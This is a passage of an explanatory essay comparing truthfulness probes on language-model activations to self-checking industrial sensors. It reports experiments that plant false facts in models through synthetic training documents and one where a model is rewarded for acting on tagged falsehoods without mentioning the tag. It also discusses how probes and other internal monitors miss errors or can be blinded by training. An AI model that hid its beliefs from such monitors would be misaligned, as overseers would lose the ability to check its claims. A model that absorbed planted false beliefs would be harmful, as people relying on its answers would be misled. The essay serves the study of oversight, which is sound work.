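Chemists sometimes had to mix a sample with oil to measure its infrared spectrum. When the oil's spectrum appeared on top of the sample's, as expected, they trusted the rest of the measurement more. Researchers could check a probe similarly by adding an irrelevant cue to half of the true statements and half of the false ones. If truth moves the average score by 0.50 and the cue moves it by 0.10 (invented numbers), they know roughly how much of a reading such a cue could explain. The experiment that added "Banana" or "Shed" to prompts at random tested a probe this way, and the probe often detected the added word instead of the answer.

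Slocum and colleagues used a related control in a second experiment. They planted 20 falsehoods and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 facts they had not planted. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each of the 60. Because some planted facts were true, the probe couldn't succeed just by recognizing planted material. It caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

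When the researchers left out the planted true facts, the probe detected more of the falsehoods about earlier events, presumably because it could use traces left by the planting. Even with the true facts included, the probe may have used some of these traces. It relied partly on features that respond to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text is, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

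Testing an instrument on known signals also shows whether a low reading is informative. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example from research on how models refuse harmful requests. The test measured how far a direction lies within a three-dimensional "moral" subspace at the token where the model decides whether to refuse. A low value would normally mean that the direction has little to do with morality. But directions already known to be moral scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while the most aligned 5% of random directions scored above 0.557.

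Activations at that token varied along only about 14.7 effective dimensions, so a three-dimensional subspace captures about 3/14.7 of a random direction's squared length, which gives a typical score of √(3/14.7) = 0.45. Random directions therefore scored about as high as moral ones, and a low score could not show that a direction was unrelated to morality. Likewise, a developer whose truthfulness probe detects nothing at some layer should check that it can detect planted errors there.

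### When the check fails along with the reading

The flow meter's hardware test was useful because the flow rate hardly affected it. In a language model, however, the same learned associations can produce both the claim and the activations that a probe reads. This is probably why the probes Cheang and colleagues trained were unreliable on errors caused by association.

A shared source also limits how much a further check can add. In that study, about 29% of the errors about the most popular people came from association, and the rest were closer to guesses. Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of the guesses and 80% of the association errors (invented rates). Each check alone misses

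0.71 × 0.10 + 0.29 × 0.80 = 30%

of all errors. If their failures were independent, both would miss 0.30², or 9%. But both do badly on the same kind of error, so together they miss

0.71 × 0.10² + 0.29 × 0.80² = 19%

even if their failures are independent within each kind. A second language model might not help much either, if it learned the same association from similar text.

A sensor isn't completely independent of its own checks. In a self-validating sensor, the same processor can calculate both the reading and the diagnosis, so a processor fault could affect both. A shared source also matters only for errors that come from it, and probes did detect some repeated mistakes in financial calculations, for example. These points support the comparison, but when a probe flags nothing, the user still can't tell whether the claim is true or is an association error that the probe tends to miss.

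### Calibration to a wrong standard

A self-checking meter can work as designed and still give wrong readings. If the standard used for calibration is 3% too high, every meter calibrated against it will have the same error. Their self-checks won't raise an alarm, because they look for faults in the meter and there are none. Similarly, a model that has learned a falsehood from its training text may repeat it without any internal sign of error.

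In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) created this situation on purpose, mainly in Qwen3-8B. They translated activations from the model's middle layers into tokens using a "Jacobian lens", a linear map that estimates how a middle-layer activation will affect the last layer. They fitted the lens to the original model and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up.

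In the original model, a false fact in the prompt raised this reading well above its usual level. Models trained on documents that asserted one falsehood still had a high reading for other falsehoods, but not for that one. The researchers also trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by its false fact in a special tag. This model's reading stayed low even for tagged falsehoods that it had not been trained on. The reading therefore depended on what the model had learned to treat as true.

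A low reading alone doesn't prove that a model believes the claim, since training might also hide the signs of disbelief. Sutradhar and Roger later rewarded the model for acting on the tagged facts without mentioning the tag. This raised their behavioural measure of belief, but they warn that training against such a measure makes the measure harder to trust.

A defender of the comparison can accept all this and reply that sensors have the same weakness. The Oxford design allows for it. From inside a sensor, a slow drift in calibration can look like a real change in the process, so the sensor can query the plant's control system, which has data from other instruments. The equivalent for a language model is to look the claim up. But engineers can trace a meter's calibration to an agreed standard, while training text mixes facts and errors, and no similar record links each thing a model has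 learned to a trusted source.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, questions the comparison at a more basic level. He accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, the family of methods behind language models, but argues that the familiar reasons for trust don't explain why:

- Past accuracy isn't enough. Models with equal test scores can behave very differently in use, and tests may not include enough of the rare cases that come up in practice.
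- A Geiger counter is reliable because radiation causes an electrical charge in its tube as a matter of physical necessity. A deep learning model is a mathematical function, with no direct causal link between the world and its output.
- Scientists trust a computer simulation because they understand the principles behind its calculations. They can write down a deep learning model's calculations but don't know what principles these carry out, if any.
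- A physicist can accept a theorem on a mathematician's word because there is a proof for others to check. If a deep learning model has reasons for its output, nobody can inspect them in that way.

Duede concludes that trust in deep learning needs its own category. Research on interpreting models, which he calls "nascent but promising", may supply part of the justification.

Duede's own examples could help the defender. Astronomers relied on telescopes before they understood how lenses magnify, and alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before modern chemistry. Duede says they could do this because a reliable physical process connected those instruments to the world, and users could find out by testing when it worked.

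This defence works better for belief-like states than for truth. A probe has a causal connection to the model's internal state, and experiments in which altering the activations changed the model's answers suggest that this state also affects what the model writes. The connection to the facts is much less direct, because the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital can affect the activations only through text that people wrote, some of which may be wrong.

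### Instruments that learn

Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, distinguishes traditional instruments from those that learn. The designers of a traditional instrument fix in advance how it turns observations into readings, and scientists interpret the readings afterwards. When an instrument learns, its training data and other modelling choices partly determine what it measures, so its readings already contain some interpretation. The truth probes that failed on negated statements are an example.

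A probe's calibration may hold only for data like those used to test it. On other data, its output can look as reliable as before but be systematically wrong. The failures of probes on new tasks fit this pattern. A physical sensor can also fail outside its operating conditions, but its makers can usually define those conditions by physical quantities such as temperature and pressure.

Žliobaitė also warns that learned instruments often compress several kinds of uncertainty into one number. The Oxford meter's flag lets an operator distinguish a degraded reading from a lost signal, whereas a probe's score doesn't show why it is uncertain. Adding a third category for claims the model has no information about seems to fix part of this problem, and developers could also add a warning for activations unlike the training examples.

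More broadly, Žliobaitė recommends that the assumptions and limits of a learned instrument be explicit, and that people remain responsible for judging its results. For a probe, this would mean reporting which model, subjects and kinds of text its developers tested it on, with its recall and false-alarm rate on each. This information would be similar to the operating range in a meter's manual, but harder to use. An operator can check whether a liquid is within a meter's temperature range, but has no equally simple way to check whether a new question is close enough to a probe's test examples.
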